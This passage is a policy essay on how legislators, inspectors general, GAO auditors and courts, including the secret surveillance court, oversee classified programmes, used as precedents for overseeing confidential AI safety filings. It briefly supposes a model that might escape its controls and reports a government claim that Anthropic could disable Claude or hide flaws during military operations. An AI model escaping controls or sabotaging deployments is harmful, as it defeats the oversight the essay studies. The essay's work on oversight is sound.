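Oversight of the CIA's interrogation programme failed in a different way, because the information that the committees' leaders received was late and, according to the Senate committee, often wrong. The agency began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, in August 2002 and told the Senate committee's leaders about them in September. When the chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information, CIA officials put off further briefings because they knew he would leave the committee in January. The Center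 for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) quotes an internal email in which the CIA's liaison to Congress described the delay as a way to "get off the hook on the cheap".

The rest of the committee learned of the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then 117 of the 119 known detainees had already entered CIA custody. Pelosi and Porter Goss, who attended the same House briefing in 2002, later disagreed about whether the CIA had told them that it was already using waterboarding.

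The Senate committee opened a full review in March 2009, after President Obama ended the programme. Its staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee approved the study in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to send the summary to the president for declassification, according to a chronology by Document Afterlives, a project at the City University of New York. In a December 2014 speech to the Senate, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Feinstein (2014) released a summary of about 500 pages. The full study runs to 6,700 pages and remains classified.

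According to Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, the committee's first finding was that the techniques were not an effective way to obtain intelligence or cooperation. The committee also found that the CIA had treated detainees far more brutally than it had told policymakers, had given the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information, and had impeded oversight by Congress, the White House and the agency's own inspector general.

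Republicans on the committee and the CIA disputed many of these conclusions. Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014) summarizes their main argument, that interrogations had produced much of the information that helped dismantle al-Qaeda's leadership. The CIA admitted making mistakes but denied misleading Congress systematically or on purpose. Critics also complained that the committee's staff had not interviewed the officers involved. Interviews might have changed the committee's view of officials' motives, but they would not have changed when most members first heard of the techniques.

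In *Additional Views*, Rockefeller called the study the most in-depth oversight the committee had ever undertaken. It shows what legislators can do with staff, documents and time, even against an agency that searched their staff's computers. It also led Congress to pass a law in 2015 limiting all government interrogators to the techniques in the Army's published manual. But the committee took more than five years to investigate and publish, and it could not help anyone the CIA had already interrogated.

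### Programmes that legislators stopped or changed

Committees have also changed secret programmes already under way. *Covert Action* (Best 1996), a study for Congress, found that legislators had used their control of funding to halt covert actions several times. In 1975 the Ford administration secretly armed two factions in Angola's civil war and briefed the committees, as the 1974 law required. After the press reported the operation, the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the money, the House agreed in January 1976, and American involvement wound down.

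In 1981 the Reagan administration told the intelligence committees that a small CIA operation would mainly stop weapons reaching rebels in El Salvador, although officials also hoped to undermine Nicaragua's government. The House committee, led by Edward Boland, became suspicious and in 1982 used the classified annex to forbid spending for the purpose of overthrowing that government. Congress wrote the ban into public law that December.

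The CIA went on to mine Nicaragua's harbours. Its director, William Casey, had mentioned this to the Senate committee in a single sentence of a long briefing, and most members missed it. In June 1984 Casey agreed to give fuller notice. *The Agency and the Hill* (Snider, 2008), a history published by the CIA, calls this agreement the Casey Accords. In October Congress cut off military aid to the Nicaraguan rebels. White House staff evaded the ban with foreign donations and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran, which they hid from the committees. The CIA's role shrank, so the committees had controlled the agency they oversaw but not the president's staff.

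Some committees have blocked plans without a public vote. In 1988 the Senate committee objected to a plan to support a coup against Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, because members feared that the plotters would kill him. The Reagan administration dropped the plan. When a coup attempt by Panamanian officers failed the next year, officials in the new Bush administration blamed the committee's restrictions. There may have been a similar case in 1983. In *The Paper Trail*, Smith mentions a *Daily News* article from that June reporting that Congress had rebuffed a plan to use the CIA to topple Suriname's ruler, Desi Bouterse, though one press report is weak evidence.

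The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy probably changed more secret decisions than any of its successors, but mostly by demanding that the government do more. Observers have credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from naval officers who opposed it.

The public record probably understates how often committees succeed. When an agency drops a bad idea after a closed hearing, everyone involved must keep quiet, while failures tend to come out through leaks and investigations. After the Iran-Contra affair, the Senate Intelligence Committee began reviewing every covert action programme each quarter and assigned staff to follow the most active ones. Such reviews may have led to many small changes that outsiders will never hear about, or to none.

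### Notice and control

The members who controlled programmes did not always know more than those who only received notice. Rockefeller, who only received notice, knew about the surveillance for nearly three years. Boland's committee received a misleading account of Nicaragua but still restricted the operation, because all its members could discuss it, its staff could investigate, and the committee could refuse money the CIA needed. The whole Senate knew enough about Angola to vote.

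Timing also mattered. The atomic energy committee and the Senate committee of 1988 both saw plans before officials had carried them out, when officials could still easily abandon them. Graham heard about the interrogation techniques when the CIA was already using them. A briefing for a few leaders may help an agency resist control, since officials can later say that Congress knew and did not object. Hayden made this point about the surveillance briefings, recalling that nobody ever suggested the agency should stop.

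Supporters of the Gang of Eight answer that it is meant to keep an operation secret while giving the president experienced advice. That argument is strong for a rescue mission that lasts a few days but much weaker for a programme that runs for years. The government may also hold warnings about AI models for years.

### When the secrets belong to companies

The comparison with intelligence oversight is weakest on funding. Congress can stop a covert action by refusing to fund it. In the case of the unanswered warning, however, the agency did nothing, and cutting its budget would leave it with fewer people to read the next filing. Congress would have to pass a law instead, for example one requiring the agency to answer a serious filing by a fixed date. The senators who wrote to the administration in August 2026 asked for an explanation but had no such deadline to enforce.

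The existing reporting duties would also be a poor fit. They apply to intelligence activities, and a safety report that a company sends to the Commerce Department does not obviously count as one. Even an agency required to report its significant failures might not regard a warning as a failure until someone had been hurt.

Company secrets bring other difficulties. Legislators are immune from lawsuits over what they say on the floor, so a developer would have no remedy if one of them revealed its methods there. Developers can also lobby the members who read their filings, and many members want the industry to succeed. Contractors lobby the intelligence committees too, but those committees deal mainly with government agencies, so the atomic energy committee is the closer precedent. It became too friendly with both the industry and the agency it was supposed to check.

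In one way, though, legislators have an easier task with AI, because the developers also have the secret information. Only the CIA and the White House could tell Graham about the interrogations. A committee that suspected an AI agency of ignoring warnings could ask each developer what it had filed, when, and what reply it had received. A company can't claim executive privilege for its own records, and the Justice Department has less reason to shield a company than to shield the president's officials. The developer in the hypothetical case would have to produce its report and admit that nobody had answered. The committee still could not see the analyst's memo without the agency's help, and it would need a chair or a majority willing to issue the subpoena.

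## The case for inspectors general and public auditors

Every large US department has an inspector general, who could read the analyst's memo without a subpoena or a committee vote. Legislators mostly learn about an agency from briefings that its own officials prepare. Auditors can spend a year on one programme, read the files behind the briefing, and compare what the agency told Congress with what its staff did. The Senate committee's study of CIA interrogation shows how much files can reveal, but such a review is exceptional for legislators and routine for auditors.

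### The Inspector General Act

Inspectors general belong to the executive branch that they examine, but Congress tried to make them independent through the Inspector General Act of 1978, now chapter 4 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The president appoints an inspector general with the Senate's consent. The law requires the president to disregard party and choose solely on integrity and on ability in certain fields, which include auditing, law and investigations but no scientific field.

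The department's head supervises the inspector general but may not stop an audit, investigation or subpoena, except in some national security matters. The president can dismiss an inspector general but, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), must first give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", a rule at issue in the dismissals of 2025.

An inspector general may see all records available to the department that relate to its programmes, whatever other laws say, unless Congress has passed a law that expressly names the inspector general and limits this access. Trade-secret law would therefore not keep an inspector general from seeing a developer's filing. Executive privilege should also be less of an obstacle than it is for Congress, because a memo that goes to an inspector general stays within the executive branch. But the access covers only what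 the department has, so if the agency's head had discussed the warning with the White House by telephone, the inspector general could not demand the White House's notes of the call.

An inspector general can subpoena documents from people outside the federal government and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The inspector general could use this power to obtain a developer's own copy of a filing and find out whether the agency had lost or ignored it. The Inspector General Act does not allow subpoenas against federal agencies. If officials refuse a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the department's head, who may be the person refusing, and describes it in the next report to Congress.

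Inspectors general report to the head of their department twice a year, by April 30 and October 31. The U.S. Code requires them to describe significant problems, recommendations that the department has not carried out, and any attempt to interfere with their independence, including through their budgets. The department's head has 30 days to send each report to Congress with comments, and must offer copies to the public within 60 days after that.

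Inspectors general can report a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem faster through what is known as a seven-day letter. The inspector general reports the problem to the department's head immediately, and the head must send the report to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days. The head may add comments, but nothing in the Act permits anyone to withhold the letter from Congress. If the inspector general knew about the unanswered warning, this would probably be the quickest way for it to reach legislators. The analyst could make sure the inspector general knew by filing a complaint. The inspector general must normally keep an employee's identity secret, and the Act forbids reprisals.

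An inspector general cannot order the department to do anything. After an audit report, the department's head has six months to decide how to respond to each recommendation and 12 months from the report's date to finish acting on it, which is a long time if a dangerous model stays in use. If the head misses the second deadline, the inspector general must keep listing the matter in the semiannual reports until the department deals with it.

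### Inquiries that a department head can block

The heads of several departments can stop an inspector general's inquiry, even one already under way, if it requires access to certain secrets. They must first determine that stopping it is necessary, for instance to preserve national security. The U.S. Code sets different rules for each department.

| Department | Subjects the secretary can close off include | What the secretary and inspector general must then do |
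|---|---|---|
| Defense | Operational plans, intelligence, and anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | The inspector general tells Congress within 30 days, and the secretary sends Congress reasons within another 30 |
| Treasury | Intelligence, criminal investigations, and policy deliberations that could move markets | The secretary gives notice and a statement of reasons |
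| Homeland Security | Intelligence, counterterrorism and undercover operations | The secretary gives the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general sends them to Congress within 30, saying whether they are justified |

The U.S. Code gives the attorney general a matching power over the Justice Department's inspector general, and the energy secretary can refuse access to restricted nuclear data and intelligence.

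A secretary who blocks an inquiry must tell Congress, which probably discourages casual use of the power. Under the U.S. Code, Congress can still seek the same information itself if the Homeland Security secretary blocks an inquiry. But Congress may learn only that an inquiry has stopped, and it may wait two months for the Defense Department's reasons. That department includes the National Security Agency, the technical lead in the federal reviews of unreleased models. The Act gives no power to block inquiries to the secretary of Commerce, whose department runs CAISI.

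### The Government Accountability Office

GAO works for Congress, so no secretary can call off one of its audits. Its head, the Comptroller General, can begin an evaluation on their own initiative or at the request of either chamber or a committee with jurisdiction. GAO (2001) told Congress that it spent almost 90% of its staff days on congressional requests, generally from committee chairs or ranking members. Since ranking members come from the minority party, legislators who lack the votes for a subpoena may still be able to get an audit.

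Federal law (31 U.S.C. § 716) requires agencies to give the Government Accountability Office (GAO) the information it needs about their activities. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General, who leads GAO, can send the agency's head a written request. The agency's head has 20 days to describe what is being withheld and why. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the president and Congress, among others, and after another 20 days can sue in federal district court in Washington. GAO must keep the records as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as the agency's staff.

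GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the White House budget director can also prevent a lawsuit by certifying that the government could withhold the record under the FOIA exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations. Whoever makes the certification must explain it fully and cannot delegate it. In the hypothetical case, GAO would probably obtain the developer's filing but might not obtain the analyst's memo, because it is advice given before a decision.

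Intelligence agencies have resisted GAO on wider grounds. According to MuckRock, the CIA and later the office of the Director of National Intelligence cited a 1988 letter in which the Justice Department asserted that GAO had no authority over "intelligence activities", and they defined the phrase so broadly that it covered everything they did. POGO's *Director of National Intelligence Is Beyond GAO's Purview* describes one such refusal. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, replied that the law did not support the agencies' position. In testimony quoted by McClanahan (2023), he said their resistance "has greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees".

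Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access rather than settling the argument itself. The result was ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011). Under the directive, agencies must generally cooperate with GAO and may not refuse it categorically. But when GAO audits "core" activities, which include intelligence collection, analysis and funding, agencies generally withhold information about them, and each agency's head decides what to release. A congressional official had complained to the Federation of American Scientists that an earlier draft kept GAO from looking at "anything that involves money or people". The final list of core activities omits personnel but keeps funding. If officials classed AI model testing as a core intelligence activity, GAO would probably see little of it.

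### The review of national security letters

The most useful precedent for an audit of AI filings is a review of the FBI by the Justice Department's inspector general. A national security letter lets the FBI demand customer records from telephone companies, banks and credit agencies without asking a judge. The records show whom people called or paid, but not what they said. After September 11, 2001, Congress let the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices sign these letters and required only that the records be relevant to a national security investigation. By the FBI's count, requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004. The Justice Department sent Congress classified totals twice a year, and Congress eventually ordered the inspector general to review how the FBI was using the letters.

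The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2007) interviewed more than 100 FBI employees and sent teams to New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco. The teams read 77 investigative files containing 293 letters and compared the letters with the statutes, the attorney general's guidelines and the FBI's own rules. They also tested the database the FBI used to compile its figures for Congress.

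Those figures were too low. The files contained 17% more letters than the database recorded. Staff had entered almost 4,600 requests too late for the reports to Congress. Incorrect entries, including a default setting that recorded the number of requests as zero, left another 477 out of those reports. The inspectors estimated that the database lacked about 8,850 requests, or 6% of the total for 2003 to 2005. Legislators could not have found these errors from the reports alone.

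The FBI had also missed most of its own violations. In those three years its staff reported 26 possible violations to headquarters lawyers, who passed 19 of them to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board. The inspectors found 22 more unreported violations in 17 of the 77 files (22%), equal to about 7.5% of the letters they reviewed. The FBI issued about 44,000 letters in terrorism and counterintelligence cases during the period, so the same rate everywhere would mean roughly 3,300 violations. This is only a rough estimate because the inspectors did not choose the files at random, though they saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual. Ten of the 22 violations were mistakes by companies that sent the wrong records or too many, and the inspectors found no intentional lawbreaking in the files.

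The most serious practice was at headquarters, where a counterterrorism unit sent three telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" between March 2003 and December 2005, asking for records on about 3,000 numbers. The letters cited an emergency and said that the FBI had already submitted subpoena requests to federal prosecutors. Inspectors checked the documents behind 25 of the letters and could not confirm any such request, and many of the letters did not concern emergencies. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and spent nearly two years advising the unit to change it but, as in the case of the unanswered warning, did not put a stop to it.

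Poor records limited the audit. Three of the four field offices had not kept signed copies of their letters, so the inspectors could not check who had signed them. The database had malfunctioned and lost an unknown amount of data. Nobody had marked which information came from the letters, so the inspectors could not tell how often it had helped in a prosecution.

The attorney general could have tried to block the review on national security grounds but did not. The inspectors gave Congress the full classified report and published a redacted version in March 2007, with ten recommendations, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The attorney general acknowledged "serious problems" and told the FBI's director that such mistakes would not be tolerated, according to a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *DOJ OIG Report Documents FBI Underreporting Use of National Security Letter*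 (2007). The inspector general took the findings to the Senate Judiciary Committee within two weeks, in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (Fine, 2007).

The FBI had changed some practices before the inspectors published their first report. In November 2006 it issued its first comprehensive guidance on which errors staff had to report, and after the inspectors asked questions, an FBI lawyer told one unit to stop issuing letters without linking them to an investigation. JURIST's *FBI national security letters review report [US DOJ]* (2008) reports that a follow-up review found the misuse had continued. But that review examined letters from 2006, before the first report came out, so it is poor evidence of whether the recommendations worked.

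### What an audit of AI filings could establish

Auditors could examine AI filings in much the same way. They would ask the agency for a list of every filing it had received and ask developers for a list of every filing they had sent, since filings missing from the agency's records are the most likely to have gone unread. For each filing they would establish when it arrived, who opened it and when, whether anyone assessed it, who received the assessment, and what the agency decided. They could then report how many filings nobody had opened, how long the typical filing waited, and whether the agency had described its work accurately to legislators.

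In the hypothetical case, inspectors general or public auditors could interview the head's staff to find out whether the head had seen the memo. If the head claimed to have settled the matter by telephone, they could check this with the developer.

Reading every filing would be better than sampling. If one filing out of 300 had been neglected, a random sample of 77 would miss it about three times in four. The FBI issued far too many letters for inspectors to read them all, but few companies train the most capable models, so an auditor could probably read everything they file.

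The audit would still depend on the agency's records and rules. If an agency keeps no log of who has opened a filing, auditors may have to rely on people's memories. The FBI's inspectors could count violations because written rules specified who had to approve a letter and what it could demand. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to review developers' internal-use summaries, so an auditor who found one unopened after a year could report a delay but not a violation of that law.

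### Judgements that an audit cannot settle

Suppose the agency's head replies that the developer's safeguards were good enough. Auditors could check whether anyone had tested the safeguards and whether the head had reached this view before the audit began. They would find it much harder to judge whether the head was right, because specialists might disagree about how easily the model could escape its controls. An inspector general can hire outside experts, but they would provide a second technical opinion, and the auditors would have no special authority to choose between the two.

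Policy is even further from an auditor's expertise. In the 2007 review, the inspectors asked whether agents should collect the records of people two or three steps removed from a suspect. They called such questions difficult and asked for clearer guidance, but did not set the limit themselves. They also did not independently measure how useful the letters were. In its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007), the FBI welcomed the inspector general's agreement about the letters' value, but the summary of the inspector general's report relies mainly on what FBI staff said about it. An AI auditor could likewise document how an agency decided to let a developer keep using a risky model, while leaving open whether the public should accept the risk.

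Audits can also encourage officials to focus on paperwork. About a third of the approval memos in the FBI sample lacked a required detail, most often whether the person under investigation was a "U.S. person". An agency can fix such omissions without making better decisions. An AI agency could answer every filing on time with a form letter and do well in an audit that measured only speed. Auditors would have to check the content of the replies as well as their timing.

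An inspector general's findings may also come late. The FBI sent its first exigent letters four years before the inspector general's report. An inspector general who found the unanswered warning could use a seven-day letter before the audit finished, but someone would still have to look at the file, or complain, while there was time to act.

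## The case for judges, and the record of the secret surveillance court

A judge can order an agency to produce a document, reconsider a decision or stop enforcing it, whereas inspectors general make recommendations and committees bargain. Federal judges hold their posts for life, so a president who dislikes a ruling can appeal it but can't dismiss the judge. Judges usually have to give reasons, which a higher court can check. If a secret assessment causes a company to lose its product or harms a member of the public, a court may be the only overseer able to provide a remedy.

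Judges, though, can't look for problems themselves and must wait for someone to bring a case. In an ordinary court, that is usually a person or company the agency has harmed, but in the FISC it is nearly always the government, which is usually also the only party the judge hears.

### Secret evidence in ordinary courts

Ordinary judges deal with confidential evidence all the time. A judge can inspect a disputed document in private, which lawyers call *in camera* review, before deciding whether the other side may see it. A judge can also issue a protective order that limits access to certain people, often a company's outside lawyers and experts, and can punish anyone who passes the evidence on. Technology companies suing each other over trade secrets rely on these orders, and a court could treat a developer's confidential filing the same way.

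Letting judges inspect secret documents in private protects no one if they decline to do so. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said that the report would reveal secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

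Congress gave judges a clearer power in public-records cases in 1974. An agency that withholds a record under FOIA must justify its refusal, and the judge may read the record and decide afresh whether the agency can withhold it. In Protect Democracy's suit over the White House's AI framework, a judge could therefore read all 60 withheld pages. But judges often accept a detailed written statement from an official instead, especially when the official cites national security.

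A developer's filing would be hard to obtain through a Freedom of Information Act request. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop received in food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm before an agency could withhold commercial information. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that such information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most confidential AI filings would probably qualify. A requester might do better by asking only for the dates of filings and official replies, because an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

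Companies can also sue to keep information secret. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. A company can still ask a court to block a release that would break another law, such as the criminal ban on officials disclosing trade secrets. A developer that feared an agency was about to give its test results to a rival could bring the same kind of suit, if it found out in time.

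*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) matters most to a company facing a secret accusation. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have told Ralls about the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply, but that Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence. An agency could therefore satisfy the ruling and still keep its main reason secret.

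### A warning with no plaintiff

None of these cases would help much with the unanswered warning. A person must normally show a concrete injury to sue in federal court, and being left alone has not injured the developer. The people the model might one day harm don't know the warning exists, and even if they did, their fear of harm might not be enough to let them sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

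A plaintiff with an injury would still need a legal duty to enforce. Federal judges can order an agency to do something it has unreasonably delayed, but *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits this power to specific actions that the law requires. A judge therefore could not order the agency's head to answer a filing unless a statute required an answer. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts also presume that they may not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action. As a result, judges are much better placed to correct misuse than neglect, unless Congress sets a deadline and gives somebody the right to sue over it.

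### A court that usually hears one side

Congress created the FISC in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, after the Church Committee had exposed decades of domestic spying without warrants. The chief justice picks its 11 members from among sitting federal trial judges, and each serves a single term of up to seven years. The Senate has already confirmed them as judges but doesn't vote on this assignment. Critics dislike letting one person choose all the members. In 2013, ten of the 11 were judges whom Republican presidents had first appointed to the federal bench.

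To monitor a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States, the government must show the surveillance court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Justice Department usually sends a draft application about a week before the final one. The court's staff lawyers read the draft, ask questions and tell the department if the judge has doubts. The department can then revise or withdraw the application. The target has no lawyer in the process and normally never learns of it.

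If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to a separate review court of three judges. For decades there was rarely anyone else who could appeal, and the review court did not hear its first case until 2002. Companies that receive orders can contest them, but few have. Yahoo did so in 2007, when the government told it to hand over customers' communications without individual warrants. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost in both courts without seeing some of the government's classified submissions.

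In 2015 Congress provided for the FISC to appoint amici, outside lawyers or experts who give a court arguments or information that the parties have not supplied. The court must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate, and it may also appoint a technical expert. The same law requires the government to consider declassifying every significant opinion and to publish as much of each as it can.

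An amicus has no client and can't appeal. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to have the court appoint amici in more cases and give them more access to the government's evidence, but the bill never became law.

### What approval rates measure

From 1979 to 2012 the FISC rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03%, which critics took as proof that it was a rubber stamp. That figure leaves out changes and withdrawals before the final application. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, had its staff count these for three months in 2013. They found that 24.4% of matters had changed substantially or been withdrawn by the government after the court raised questions.

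The federal courts' administrative office now publishes fuller figures. In 2018 the surveillance court received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, denied 42 in part and denied 30 outright. The judges therefore refused 2.3% outright and changed or partly denied another 23%. Ordinary judges also approve nearly every criminal wiretap application, probably because prosecutors don't submit ones they expect to lose.

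Even the better numbers measure only how often judges objected to what they read. A judge who modifies a quarter of all applications may still approve others that contain false statements.

### Telephone records

In May 2006 the FISC allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of nearly all calls that certain American telephone companies handled. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The law allowed the government to demand business records that were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the few calls that mattered.

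The court accepted this and renewed the orders about every 90 days. No judge wrote a full explanation of the theory until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked one of the orders. Until then, most of the public did not know how broadly the court interpreted "relevant".

The leak let the American Civil Liberties Union show that the government had collected its records, so it could prove an injury, which the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* could not. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York heard both sides and held unanimously that the law had never authorized the programme. It called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later. More than a dozen FISC judges had approved the programme by then. It is unlikely that they were all careless, but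 they had heard only the government's side of a difficult question.

The judges had also been given wrong facts. The court had allowed analysts to search the records only for phone numbers that they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told Judge Walton that the agency had been checking each day's new records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. Agency officials had described the list incorrectly to the court since 2006. They later explained that no single person at the agency had fully understood how the system worked.

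Walton concluded that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the agency ask the court's permission for each search, except in emergencies. No inspector general could have imposed so strong a remedy, but Walton could do so only because the government had confessed, nearly three years late. In 2011 another FISC judge, John Bates, learned that the agency had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under a different programme. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

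Walton told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance". It has no auditors of its own, so it relies on the Justice Department to check the agencies.

### The Carter Page applications

An individual application can be as unreliable as a description of a large programme. In October 2016 the FBI obtained permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and it renewed that permission three times. A different FISC judge approved each of the four applications. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to hide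 this relationship and later pleaded guilty.

The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation, but did not receive satisfactory explanations for the errors. The Justice Department conceded that the last two applications had lacked a sufficient basis. The 2015 reforms did not require the court to appoint an amicus because the case raised no new question of law, and nobody argued Page's side.

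To find out if the case was unusual, the inspector general then sampled 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. The FBI is supposed to keep a file with evidence for each factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general reported that the FBI could not find four of the files, and that the other 25 all had apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 per application on average. But the Justice Department later reviewed the applications and judged that only four of roughly 200 confirmed errors were material. Still, the FISC had approved the applications without knowing about any of these errors. The court found out because auditors could compare the applications with the FBI's files, which its judges could not do.

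### Searches of foreign-intelligence data

Under Section 702 of the surveillance act, which Congress added in 2008, the FISC reviews the government's general rules once a year instead of approving individual targets. The rules govern how the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Americans who talk to those foreigners appear in the data too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

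The FISC has repeatedly found that the FBI broke its rules for these searches. In an October 2018 opinion, it described searches that staff had run using more than 70,000 identifiers of people with access to FBI buildings and systems, against the advice of the FBI's own lawyers. In April 2022 it called the violations "persistent and widespread". FBI staff had looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and one analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the identifiers had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search. Justice Department reviewers had found most of these violations. By April 2023 the court saw considerable improvement, after the FBI had changed its search systems and training.

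The 2018 case is also the best evidence for amici, because without them the court would have heard only the government's reading of the law. The FBI did not want to record which of its searches concerned Americans. The amici argued that the law required these records, and that staff should write down a reason before reading a search's results. The court largely agreed, the review court upheld the record-keeping requirement in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures.

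Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024. A proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The final law instead required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before these searches, and banned most searches intended only to find evidence of crime. It required the FISC to appoint an amicus for the annual review unless the judge finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. Senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees may now attend the court's hearings.

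In 2026 Congress could not agree on another renewal. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a procedural vote in early June. The House failed to pass a short extension on June 11, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the authority lapsed the next day.

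Collection has continued although legislators have declined to renew the programme, because the FISC, a secret court, approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets the government keep collecting until that expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that intelligence leaders and the attorney general asked Congress in November to restore the authority, and that legislators had not decided by November 18 whether to do so in the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, wanted a renewal before the new Congress arrives in January, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

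### Anthropic's two lawsuits

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any court deciding an AI safety matter in secret, though a sealed case might leave no public trace. The closest known dispute is between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and both courts involved have published their rulings.

The dispute concerned military contracts, not confidential filings. Anthropic would not let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two different statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days later, much less time than most audits take.

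The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by Judge Rita Lin, shows what can happen when the accused company gets to reply. The government based its designation of Anthropic entirely on a four-page memo, in which it warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic did not see the papers behind the designation until it had sued. It then gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide flaws in future versions. Citing *Ralls*, Lin found that advance notice would have let the company correct the mistake, and she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to due process and free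 speech.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in September, two to one, under the other statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. It held that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since the department sent its supporting materials on March 19 and then rejected the company's reply. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute covers deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open refusal. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

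Neither court is known to have relied on closed evidence. Lin's account of the facts draws on emails, letters, social media posts and sworn declarations, and mentions nothing classified. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no filing in the D.C. Circuit case up to late August marked as sealed, classified or for the judges alone. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a public docket may omit such filings. The statute in the D.C. Circuit case allows the government to show judges classified evidence that the company can't see. Judges don't have to use such evidence, and the Supreme Court decided the TikTok case in 2025 without the classified evidence the government had offered.

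### If a court ruled on a model in secret

If the California case had been closed and one-sided, like a FISC hearing, Lin would have read a memo in which a senior official said that Anthropic could interfere with military operations, and nobody would have been there to dispute this. She might have doubted the memo, but she would have had little to test it against. The FISC's judges were in that position with the alert list and with Page.

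A secret AI court would have an easier job than the surveillance court in one respect, because a developer usually already knows what its model can do, while the target of a wiretap can't be told about it. If an agency ordered a company to withdraw a model, as the government in effect did to Anthropic in June 2026, the judge could hear from the company about the facts without alerting a surveillance target. The company still couldn't answer classified test results it wasn't allowed to read. An amicus with a security clearance could, but only with help from someone who understands the tests. The National Security Agency took years to notice that it was misdescribing its own alert list, and a lawyer reading a summary of a model evaluation could easily miss a similar error. The amicus would therefore need to see the full results and question the officials who ran the tests.

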